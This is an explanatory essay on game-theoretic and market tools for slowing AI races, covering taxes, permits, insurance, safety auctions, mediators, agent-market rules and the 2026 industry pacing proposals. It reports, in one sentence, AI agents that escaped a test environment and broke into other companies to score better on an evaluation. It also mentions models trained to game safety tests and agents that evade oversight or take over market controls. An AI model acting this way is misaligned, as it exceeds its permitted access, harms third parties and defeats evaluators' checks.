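A profit tax has no effect on automation in the basic model because it reduces gains and losses by the same proportion. In a race that could end in catastrophe, it reduces only the gains, because the government takes part of a developer's profits but doesn't bear part of its losses in a disaster.

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a race between three firms carried a 25% chance of doom. A 50% tax on the winner's gain would lead the firms to spend more on safety, lowering that chance to about 18%.

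Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits at companies that build the largest models, but point out that these taxes don't price any particular harm. They could still reduce racing by making winning less valuable. The government would need to measure worldwide profits. Developers that cared more about power or prestige than money would respond less, and a state that developed AI itself wouldn't respond at all.

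### Permits: fixing the amount instead of the price

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a fixed number of permits for an activity, and firms can buy and sell them. If the government gave the seven firms permits for 35% of their tasks, the price of a permit would settle at 0.30, the same as the corrective tax.

Permits and taxes give different results when AI improves. If the cost of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.10, firms paying the tax would automate 55% of their tasks, the new joint optimum. With a fixed number of permits, firms would stay at 35% and the permit price would rise to 0.50. New firms couldn't raise total automation either, unless the government issued more permits. Permits would protect jobs more reliably, but firms would lose profit that a tax would allow.

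Bornstein and Bedi propose cap-and-trade for the computing power that companies use to run AI models. They want to make AI more efficient, lower its emissions and help small companies compete. They leave out the computing used to train models because they fear that capping it would harm research. Their plan therefore wouldn't slow a race to build more capable systems.

In their model, a company gets better results from more computing, but with diminishing returns. If *a* is the cost of a unit of computing and *b* the price of a permit, the company uses

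x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),

where k describes how quickly results improve (it isn't the k of the automation model). With k at 1 and *a* at 0.01, the company uses 10 units when there is no permit system. If permits also cost 0.01, it uses about 7. The number of free permits the company receives doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how many permits the company buys or sells, but not how much computing it uses.

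That is true only while the free allocation is fixed, and the proposed rule for handing out permits could undo the effect. Each year a company would receive

computing used × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor,

where the regulator can adjust the last factor for each company. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would use one permit to do more computing now and earn about one back in later years. It would pay almost nothing for the extra computing, and total use could keep growing. The plan would still reward companies for using less electricity per calculation, which is its main purpose.

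A permit system meant to slow an AI race would have to cover training, and it would need different rules on trading and saving permits from those in a carbon market. A ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so it makes sense to sell permits to the highest bidder. In an AI race, the highest bidder may be the developer closest to a dangerous capability. Saved permits could also let a developer speed up sharply after several slow years. Regulators would have to measure the computing used in each training run, and a developer could evade the limit by training abroad, hiding computing or dividing a project among companies. Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if nobody cheated, because developers could build more capable models with the same computing power.

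### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In principle this passes the price test, since a company that expects to pay for every accident gains from each precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. However, a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and releasing its model carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million because it can't pay more than it has. A precaution costing $300 million would halve the risk and so prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't take it.

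Compulsory insurance could change that decision. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would need to charge about $1 billion. If the precaution cut the premium to $500 million, the developer would save more than it spent. The insurance has to be compulsory, because no developer would choose to pay $1 billion for protection against an expected loss of $100 million.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers could encourage safety through premiums, conditions and exclusions. It cites owners of American commercial property, who responded to rising premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. Insurers can inspect a roof, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a safety measure has made an AI model less dangerous. If they can't tell, they won't lower the premium, and insurance gives the developer no reason to pay for the measure.

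Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If thousands of companies build on the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital, but not enough to cover the largest disasters, and no insurance could compensate anyone after human extinction. Unsettled law on who is liable for harm caused by AI makes premiums harder to set. Some companies already sell AI insurance, but it is unclear whether any government required AI developers to buy it by late 2026.

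Insurance could also change the game developers are playing. In the earlier race between safe and unsafe teams, with a 30% risk of disaster, a team gained 20 by being unsafe if its rival was safe, and 35 if its rival was unsafe. If insurers charged unsafe teams an extra 25, the dilemma would become a coordination game, in which each team does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. A charge above 35 would make safety the dominant strategy. The insurer would have to collect the money in advance, because a team that has lost everything in a disaster can't pay.

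Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit, which works in a similar way. AI companies could pay it before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems for a set period. The government wouldn't need to estimate each model's risk, but it would have to trace harm to the right model. The most a company can lose under this rule is its deposit, so the rule adds no deterrence beyond that amount. Under either rule, a company could try to limit what it stands to lose by putting its riskiest work in a small subsidiary, or by operating from a country with weaker rules.

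### Paying developers to beat the safety standard

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. If reaching the standard costs $30 million, a developer that wants to sell its model spends $30 million and stops. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose adding a reward for doing better than a rival.

Developers submit their models to a regulator, which bans any that fall below the standard. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent.

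Developers may value the bonus differently, and each knows only its own value. If F(z) is the share of developers who value it at less than z, a developer who values it at v does best by spending

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where p is the cost of meeting the standard. Suppose the values are spread evenly between zero and $50 million. A developer who values the bonus at $40 million has an 80% chance of winning it and spends $16 million more than the standard requires. Spending less would reduce its chance of winning by more than the saving is worth, and spending more would cost more than it adds. The average developer spends an extra $8 million or so.

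This is an equilibrium, so the extra safety doesn't depend on developers keeping a promise. Developers also now compete on safety, because each gains by being safer than the next. In simulations with assumed values, the auction raised spending on safety by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. No regulator has produced these gains in practice.

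The regulator has to reduce safety to a single score that is hard to fake. To test the assumption that a better score costs more, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to be fairer across racial groups. As the share of minority faces in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the average unfairness score fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Regulators have no measure as simple as this for whether a powerful model might help someone build a weapon or might escape human control. If the score missed such a danger, developers would compete to improve their scores while the danger remained.

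Developers could also train their models to pass the test, or agree to do only the minimum, which would be easier with few competitors. The ban on deployment would still let a developer use an unapproved model inside its own company, including to build the next one, so the auction would do little about dangers that arise before a model goes on sale. Rewarding developers with faster approval would also be risky, because it would leave less time to find what the score had missed.

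## Can platforms and market rules make the better outcome hold?

A tax on automation works only if a government can measure what firms do and make them pay. Some researchers would rely more on platforms, which are organizations or programs that firms, buyers or AI agents use because they expect to gain. A platform could make decisions for its users, change what suppliers earn money for, or set the rules for trade between AI agents.

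### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator makes decisions for players who choose to delegate to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance.

In the original two-firm example, both firms automate and each loses 3, although neither would lose anything if both kept their workers. Suppose each firm can either decide for itself or let a mediator decide. If both firms delegate, the mediator keeps both workers. If only one delegates, the mediator automates that firm's job.

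| | B delegates | B keeps | B automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |
| **A keeps** | −5, +2 | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| **A automates** | −3, −3 | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If both firms delegate to the mediator, each gets 0. If one firm leaves, the mediator automates for its rival, so the firm that left gets −3 if it automates too and −5 if it keeps its worker. Neither firm gains by leaving, so mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium, and both workers keep their jobs.

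Delegating is never worse for a firm than automating, and it is better if the rival delegates too. So, unlike in a coordination game, a firm can delegate without trusting its rival to do the same. Mutual automation is still an equilibrium, but either firm could switch to delegating without losing anything. With an entry fee of 1, though, a firm that delegated while its rival automated would get −4 instead of −3. The mediator could avoid this by charging only when both firms delegate. It could then take almost 3 from each, nearly everything they gain by cooperating.

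The mediator must be able to bind the firms. If a firm could delegate and then automate anyway, the prisoner's dilemma would return. The mediator might get enough control by supplying both firms' AI systems, but it would also have to stop them from buying AI elsewhere.

A mediator also can't hold firms to an outcome that is worse for them than leaving. In the variant where workers spend half their wages elsewhere, each firm gets +2 if both automate, so neither would let a mediator retain its worker if that left the firm with 0.

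The mediator's response to a firm that leaves matters more when there are more firms. In the seven-firm example, each firm earns 0.061 per task if a mediator holds all seven to automating 35% of their tasks, and 0.016 if they decide for themselves and automate 65%. If one firm leaves and the mediator responds by automating 65% of tasks at the other six, the firm that left earns only 0.016, less than it would have earned by staying. But the six remaining clients do best if the mediator automates 40% of their tasks, and the firm that left would then earn 0.091, more than it earned by staying.

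The mediator therefore has to threaten to cut its own clients' profits from 0.048 to 0.016 per task, and the firms have to believe it. The arrangement also fails if a single firm refuses to join, and everyone then returns to 65%.

### When the players choose AI agents

When companies use AI agents to negotiate or trade, each company's best choice of agent depends on what the other side uses. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a game. In their example, two parties use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can choose an expensive model or a cheap one, and better models create more value for the parties to share. Party 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes negotiation more efficient but gives Party 2 a larger share.

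| Agents | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, because both parties would do better with expensive models and no tool. If a platform bans the tool, both choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47. But Party 2 ends up 0.05 worse off than before the ban, so it has a reason to oppose the ban or move to another platform.

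A payment could solve this. If Party 1 paid 0.30 to Party 2 for leaving the tool off, Party 2 would do best to leave it off whatever Party 1 chose. Both parties would gain, ending up with 4.32 and 4.15 respectively.

A mediator that chose both parties' agents could also make both parties better off. It could toss a coin to choose between the two outcomes without the tool, which would give Party 1 about 4.27 on average and Party 2 about 4.04. If only one party let the mediator choose its agent, the mediator would give it the agent it uses in the equilibrium, and the other party could get no more than 3.90. As with the two firms, this works only if neither party can swap its agent afterwards.

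Coordination games need less control. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents must use the same format to communicate, but one party prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. Each party gets 5 if both agents use the format it prefers, 3 if both use the other format, and −2 if the formats differ. A mediator can toss a coin and tell both parties which format to use. Each then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

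The mediator could instead promise the first party a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second party doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first party's best choice whatever the second party does, so the second party uses it too and the mediator never has to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz cite a 2003 proof that such promises can turn an existing equilibrium into one in which each player has a dominant strategy.

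The two firms can't use this trick, because keeping both workers is not an equilibrium of their original game. If a mediator only advises them to keep their workers, each still gains 2 by automating. To change that with bonuses alone, the mediator would have to pay each firm more than 2 every time.

### Paying suppliers for the benefit they deliver

An AI company that charges a monthly subscription earns the same whether its assistant helps a customer learn or just keeps them talking. One customer paying $20 a month can't negotiate a better contract, but thousands together might. In June 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposed organizations that would use AI to negotiate for large groups of buyers and pay suppliers according to how much those buyers benefit. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the nonprofit institute,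 said an intermediary could bring together 10,000 people who use an assistant for learning or personal growth. It could then offer the company more than its usual price if they do well, and less if they don't.

The intermediary would first interview people about what they want and later check whether they got it. It would group buyers with similar aims, then invite suppliers to bid for each group. Each bid would include a floor price and a ceiling price, and the final payment would depend on the results. A supplier confident of good results could accept a low floor in return for a high ceiling. The intermediary would choose suppliers based on their bids and past performance. Since results can take months, it would also offer insurance or financing to suppliers waiting to be paid.

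Suppose an AI company can design its assistant to teach people or to keep them engaged. The teaching design helps 70% of users reach their goals. The engaging design helps only 30%, but it also earns $2 a month per user from advertising. With a $20 monthly subscription, the company earns $20 per user from the teaching design and $22 from the engaging one. An intermediary offers to replace the flat subscription with a payment that rises steadily from $10 per user if nobody reaches their goals to $30 if everyone does. The teaching design then earns $24 per user and the engaging design $18, including advertising, so the company earns more by teaching people and doesn't have to promise anything.

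In this example, the gap between floor and ceiling has to be more than $5 for the teaching design to earn more than the engaging one. If the company accepted only prices between $18 and $22, it would earn $20.80 from the teaching design and $21.20 from the engaging one. Suppliers may prefer a narrow range because it protects them from bad results they can't fully control. One reader of the proposal gave the example of a gym, which can't make its members exercise. But a narrow range can also leave the equilibrium unchanged.

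Similar contracts already work in some industries. Airlines pay maintenance companies according to whether their aircraft can fly, some health insurers tie payments to patients' health, and cloud computing contracts tie payment to how reliably the service runs. These results are fairly easy to measure. The institute argues that AI could make it cheap to assess less tangible benefits, such as whether a person's friendships have improved.

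### Would the intermediary last?

Suppliers would have a strong incentive to game the assessment. In the example, the engaging design would become the more profitable one again if flattery raised its measured success from 30% to more than 60%. This is a realistic worry, because in El and Zou's experiment, models that learned from an audience's approval often made more false claims. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025) acknowledges that satisfied users may have got what they wanted or may have been subtly manipulated, with no clear way to tell which.

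People can also misjudge a product even when nobody is trying to make it look good. Another reader of the Meaning Alignment Institute's proposal cited a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Tests of what people have learned would be harder to distort than interviews, but no such test exists for a meaningful life.

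The institute suggests four ways to keep intermediaries honest. They would be audited nonprofits, exist only to measure results accurately and direct payments, compete for users, and make their assessment methods transparent. But suppliers could use a published method to train their products to score well. Competition would also split buyers among intermediaries, and an intermediary gets better terms by representing more buyers. If one intermediary represented most buyers, it could largely decide which suppliers survived. It would also know a great deal about its members, because the institute wants it to learn about their finances, the people close to them and what they find meaningful.

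Suppliers could also bypass the intermediary. A popular AI company might refuse the intermediary's terms and sell directly to users, many of whom would follow it because they are used to its assistant. A rival could offer an engaging assistant at a lower price. The contract gives a supplier a reason to help buyers only while those buyers stay in the group.

Edelman argues that many races to the bottom happen because markets are a poor measure of what people want. Sugary breakfast cereal, for example, sells well to people who later regret eating it. This may explain some harm to consumers, but it doesn't explain the two-firm example, in which the owners know exactly what they want and still end up with less of it. Customers wouldn't necessarily help the workers, because automation can lower the prices customers pay. An intermediary representing customers would save the jobs only if it also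 represented the workers, or if its members cared enough to pay each firm more than 2 for keeping its worker.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test its idea on 200 people in the summer of 2025. According to its *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, an AI system would spend $20,000 on activities that participants might find meaningful, and researchers would compare the results with those of participants' ordinary spending. The project received funding, and the institute said early results would follow.

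In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute was still looking for people to try an app that suggested activities for friends, and it planned to add the contracts later (*Looking for testers for a Social App*). The institute appears to have published no findings from the 200-person trial. The posts listed on its website in April 2026 included none, and it is unclear whether the trial took place.

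Even a successful trial would leave open the hardest question, which is whether the better outcome would hold in a large market. The institute warned that 200 participants might not include the cheats and bad actors that such a market would attract.

### Rules for markets where AI agents trade

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing AI systems book restaurant tables. Each does its job well for its own users by making extra bookings so that they can be sure of a seat. But the restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get one.

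A deposit could prevent this. If an extra booking is worth $3 to a user, losing a $5 deposit for each unused table would make it unprofitable. But a restaurant might lose customers to its neighbors if it were the only one to require deposits. A booking platform could require a deposit at every restaurant at once.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider what would happen if AI agents did much of the economy's buying and selling. They compare such a market to high-speed share trading, where automated systems helped cause the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse. They suggest a "sandbox economy", a market for AI agents with controlled links to the human economy, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside that market.

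No company can create that separation alone, because it depends on what the others do. If other companies let their agents trade freely with the outside world, a company that restricts its own agents loses business without making the economy much safer.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, proposes rules for such markets. The table shows some of these rules and ways to get around them.

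| Rule | What it does | How someone might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ties each agent to a legal owner | Run agents through a company with few assets |
| Reputation | Keeps agents with a bad record out of important work | Trade with one's own agents to build a good record |
| Stakes | Makes an agent's owner put up money that it loses if the agent cheats | Mislead whoever judges the agent's work |
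| Charges for harm to others | Makes harmful actions cost more | Trade outside the market |
| Trading halts | Slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous | Stay just below the level that triggers a halt |

These rules depend on one another. If an agent could gain $20 by cheating and an overseer would catch it a quarter of the time, its stake would have to be more than $80 to make cheating unprofitable. If the owner of a banned agent could register a new one for $1, the ban would cost little unless customers avoided newcomers. Identity also lets agents reward and punish one another. The cooperative strategy in Kang's experiments relied on retaliation, which wouldn't deter an agent that could return under a new name.

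A platform can charge for some kinds of harm more easily than a government can, because it sees each action as it happens. For example, Tomašev and colleagues describe a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with repetitive material makes it slower and less useful for the others. The platform could compare each new entry with what the database already holds and charge more for repetition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so the right charge depends on the case.

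Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones if buyers can't tell them apart. Certificates could help careful agents charge more, at least when a mistake would hurt the buyer.

Trading halts have the same weakness as other fixed targets. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just under the limit, so they recommend triggers that change and that agents can't see. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants the opposite for its intermediaries, which is transparency. Hidden rules are harder to game, but they make it harder for outsiders to check whether the operator is being fair.

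A market operator can sometimes remove the reason for a race without monitoring anyone. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, so a trader can profit by being slightly faster than the rest. Suppose being first is worth 10 a day to two trading firms, and a faster connection costs 4 a day. If neither buys one, each is first half the time and gets 5. If only one firm buys, it gets 6 and its rival gets nothing. If both buy, each gets 1, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

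*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) discusses frequent batch auctions, which could end this race. The exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Arriving a fraction of a second earlier then usually gives a firm no advantage, so neither firm has much reason to buy the faster connection. The drawback is that prices no longer adjust continuously.

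Orderly markets can still be unequal. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If assistants negotiate thousands of times a day, small advantages could add up to large ones. Identity checks and trading halts would not reduce this inequality.

### What the operator has to control

Software agents could use a smart contract in a role close to that of the mediator in the two-firm example. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Two agents could give it control of their money, and it would release the money only if both had kept to the agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests using smart contracts as commitment devices in this way.

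This is easiest when the program can check the result itself, for example whether a payment arrived. It can't judge the quality of a legal brief. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could assess such work, but warn that it would need protection from agents that try to manipulate it.

| Design | Evidence so far | What the operator must control |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that decides for firms | Mathematical result that holds if the payoffs are right | Each firm's decision to automate |
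| Payment for benefit delivered | In use where results are easy to measure, but a proposal without published results for personal benefits | A reliable measure of benefit, and access to many buyers |
| Batch auctions | Economic analysis of high-speed trading | The order in which the exchange handles trades |
| Identity, stakes, charges and halts for AI agents | Proposals, many of them undeveloped | Access to a market that agents can't easily avoid |

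A firm can lay off its staff without using any market for AI agents, and a developer doesn't need a platform's permission to train a more powerful model. A platform that supplied AI to most firms could influence both decisions, but it would have a lot of power itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, could take over a market's central controls and disable them or use them against others.

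Trivedi and colleagues add that such arrangements last only while people accept them as legitimate. People who have no say in the rules may ignore them or leave.

### Private regulators that compete

A government might lack the staff and technical knowledge to oversee these markets itself. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. As Tomašev and colleagues describe the idea, licensed private organizations, such as auditors and insurers, would oversee AI companies and compete to certify that those companies meet public safety goals. Competition could lead these private regulators to find cheaper and better ways to test AI systems.

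Competition for clients could also lead private regulators to be lenient. Suppose two regulators split ten AI developers evenly, and each developer pays its regulator 2 a year. If both regulators are strict, each earns 10. If only one relaxes its tests, it attracts all ten developers and earns 20, while the other earns nothing until it relaxes its tests too. Each regulator therefore gains 10 by being lenient, whatever the other does. Both would relax their tests and earn the same as before, but the public would be less safe.

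The government could prevent this by taking away the licenses of lenient regulators. If a license is worth 100 in future income, a regulator does better by staying strict if the yearly chance of being caught is above 10%. The government would then only have to inspect two regulators instead of ten developers. But it would still need to recognize a weak safety test, which is difficult when nobody has a good measure of the danger. The government could also assign developers to regulators at random, which would remove the reward for leniency but also much of the competition.

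The idea is still a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues cite no working example for AI.

### How an unused model can change the rules

Regulators and platforms usually choose rules to suit the available technology, so a company might change the rules by releasing something new. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* that this can happen even if nobody uses the new technology. They call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

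In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each choose one of four AI models to bargain for them. A regulator who wants the fairest possible result sets the rules of bargaining, such as whether the models may send each other messages. Under the best rules, Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.

Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too. Under the existing rules, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.99. Neither side wants to use the fifth model under the new rules, but its release has still left Alice with more than before (0.52) and Bob with less (0.46).

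To find out how often this could happen, Shapira and colleagues used records of about 80,000 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 AI models. They calculated the equilibrium for every set of two or more models under each set of rules, then checked what changed when they added one more model. They did this more than 50,000 times for each type of game and each of the regulator's goals. The old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the additions.

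The additions often helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither side used the new model. That figure counts every case in which the two sides' payoffs moved in opposite directions, whether or not the side that gained would have released the model, so it doesn't measure successful manipulation. No developer in the data chose a release to influence a regulator.

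The study simulates markets with two participants and a regulator that knows how every model will perform, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Shapira and colleagues say it doesn't show that the effect has happened in a real market. Real regulators also change their rules much more slowly, which would make them harder to manipulate in this way but leave outdated rules in place for longer.

When Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban any one model, the effect became more common in every type of game, even though banning the fifth model in the example would restore the original result. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the effect's share of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost rose from 25% to 41%. The power to ban gives the regulator more ways to respond to a new release, and its best response may be to ban a different model and change the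 rules as well.

The power to ban never lowers the regulator's own score, because the regulator can choose to ban nothing. But that score leaves out some of what matters to Alice and Bob. A regulator could prevent the effect by promising never to change its rules in response to a release, but developers could then exploit outdated rules. In the example, the regulator would have to let Alice use the new model and accept a fairness score of 0.976 instead of 0.99.

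## Can rivals agree to slow down, and would the agreement hold?

Taxes, mediators and licensed regulators all need somebody to run them. Rivals that compete year after year can also enforce restraint themselves, with each threatening to abandon it if another does.

In the original two-firm example, automating is the dominant strategy if the firms choose only once. If they choose again every year, each can follow a simple rule: keep its worker as long as its rival does, and automate forever once the rival has automated. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next year's profit as a share of the same profit this year. Breaking the arrangement doesn't pay if

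2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.4. The payoffs give the same minimum directly. It is what a firm gains by automating alone instead of sharing restraint, divided by the gap between automating alone and mutual automation, or (2 − 0)/(2 − (−3)).

A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's passes this test easily. The threat is also believable, because a firm whose rival has automated loses less by automating (−3) than by keeping its worker (−5).

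Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, since two firms that expect each other to automate every year will still automate. It also cannot save the jobs in the variant where both firms gain from mutual automation, because retaliation would not hurt either firm.

### What weakens the threat

The table changes one thing at a time in the two-firm example and shows how much firms must then care about the future for restraint to hold.

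| Change | Lowest value firms can put on next year's profit |
|---|---|
| None | 40% of this year's |
| Three firms instead of two | 55% |
| Seven firms instead of two | 65% |
| A 30% chance each year that the competition ends | 57% |
| The rival takes two years to respond instead of one | 63% |
| The first firm to automate keeps extra customers and later loses only 1 a year | 67% |

With more firms, each gains more by breaking the pact. Slow detection weakens the pact because a firm that breaks it collects its payoff of 2 every year until somebody notices. But even a slow response can deter a patient firm. At 90%, the threat still works if the rival takes eight years to respond.

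If firms could rehire after automating, they could punish a breach with one year of mutual automation and then both go back to employing people. At 90%, the offender would lose 2.7 in that year, more than the 2 it gained. If they can't rehire, every retaliation is permanent, including one that starts because a firm mistook a bad year for a breach. And if the firm that automated first keeps enough customers to end up no worse off than under mutual restraint, the threat of automating in return can't deter it.

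A prize that ends the game is the most serious problem for AI developers. Permanent retaliation costs a firm 27 in today's terms if it values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. If a breach also brings a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 50 before the rival can respond, the firm still expects to lose about 10 by breaking the pact. At a 40% chance, it expects to gain about 6. A known final year would be worse still, because nobody could punish a breach in that year and both firms would plan to automate then. That would leave no threat to deter a breach the year before, and so on back to the start.

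### When only some firms join

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out what happens when M of the N firms agree on the automation rate that is best for them together, while the rest decide alone. The members choose

(s − Mℓ/N)/k,

where s is the saving per task, ℓ the lost spending and k the difficulty of integrating AI. Only a pact of all N firms reaches the joint optimum. The table applies their formulas to the seven-firm example.

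| Firms in the pact | Members automate | Outsiders automate | Member's profit per task | Outsider's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | – | 0.016 |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 40% | 65% | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 35% | – | 0.061 | – |

If six firms act together and one stays out, the industry would automate 44% of its tasks on average instead of 65%, which is most of the reduction a full agreement would achieve. But the outsider earns almost twice as much as each member, so every member would rather be the outsider.

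The pact shrinks if firms can join and leave freely and the remaining members then adjust in their own interest. A member of a four-firm pact earns 0.028 but would earn 0.031 if it left and the other three stayed. With three members, no firm gains by leaving, so the pact stays at three firms and the industry still automates about 61% of its tasks.

The threat of retaliation could keep all seven firms to the agreement. If every firm would return to 65% automation after a breach, a firm will keep to 35% as long as it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But this works only if the others notice the breach, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that they won't, because how much a firm automates is an internal matter that rivals can't observe or verify. If one firm went from 35% to 65%, each rival would lose less than 1% of its sales (using the earlier figure of 10 for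 outside customers' spending), a drop it could mistake for a slow quarter.

They also consider whether workers could bargain instead, perhaps with an AI agent negotiating for each of them. This could raise severance pay and so reduce the harm. But the owners of rival firms bear the rest of the lost sales, and they have no part in a deal between a company and its own staff.

### The slowdown that AI companies proposed in 2026

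Leading AI developers are few and watch each other closely, so a pact should be easier for them than for call centers. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios story. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, employees of the leading companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which asked the US government to support an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

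The heads of the companies followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

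Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a coordination game, their agreement might have been enough for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the announcements.

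President Trump and six AI companies then signed an accord on "super intelligence" on September 29, but it was much weaker than a pact on speed. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

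Anthropic went further on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits are meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. But if a generation takes four months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 12%.

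The delay is better evidence of good faith than a signature, because a company that stops work for six weeks gives something up, though Anthropic may not have given up much. Karpf (2026), who objected to letting the industry police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already ahead. A rule that held every developer to the same speed would also keep them in the same order, which suits the leader best. A company in third place would agree only if it feared a catastrophe more than it wanted to overtake. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news, so investors don't seem to have punished the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

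The goal had also narrowed by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked only for a slower pace. He also defended a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that staying in front to set an example also pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei says that setting an example works to some extent from second place too.

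### What could outside evaluators check?

A company's release of a model is public, but the company may have been using the model internally for months by then. To check whether the company was keeping to an agreement to slow down, a rival would need to know how much computing power it was using for training, whether it had finished the agreed safety tests, and whether it had started using the new model to build the next one before the waiting period ended.

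This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

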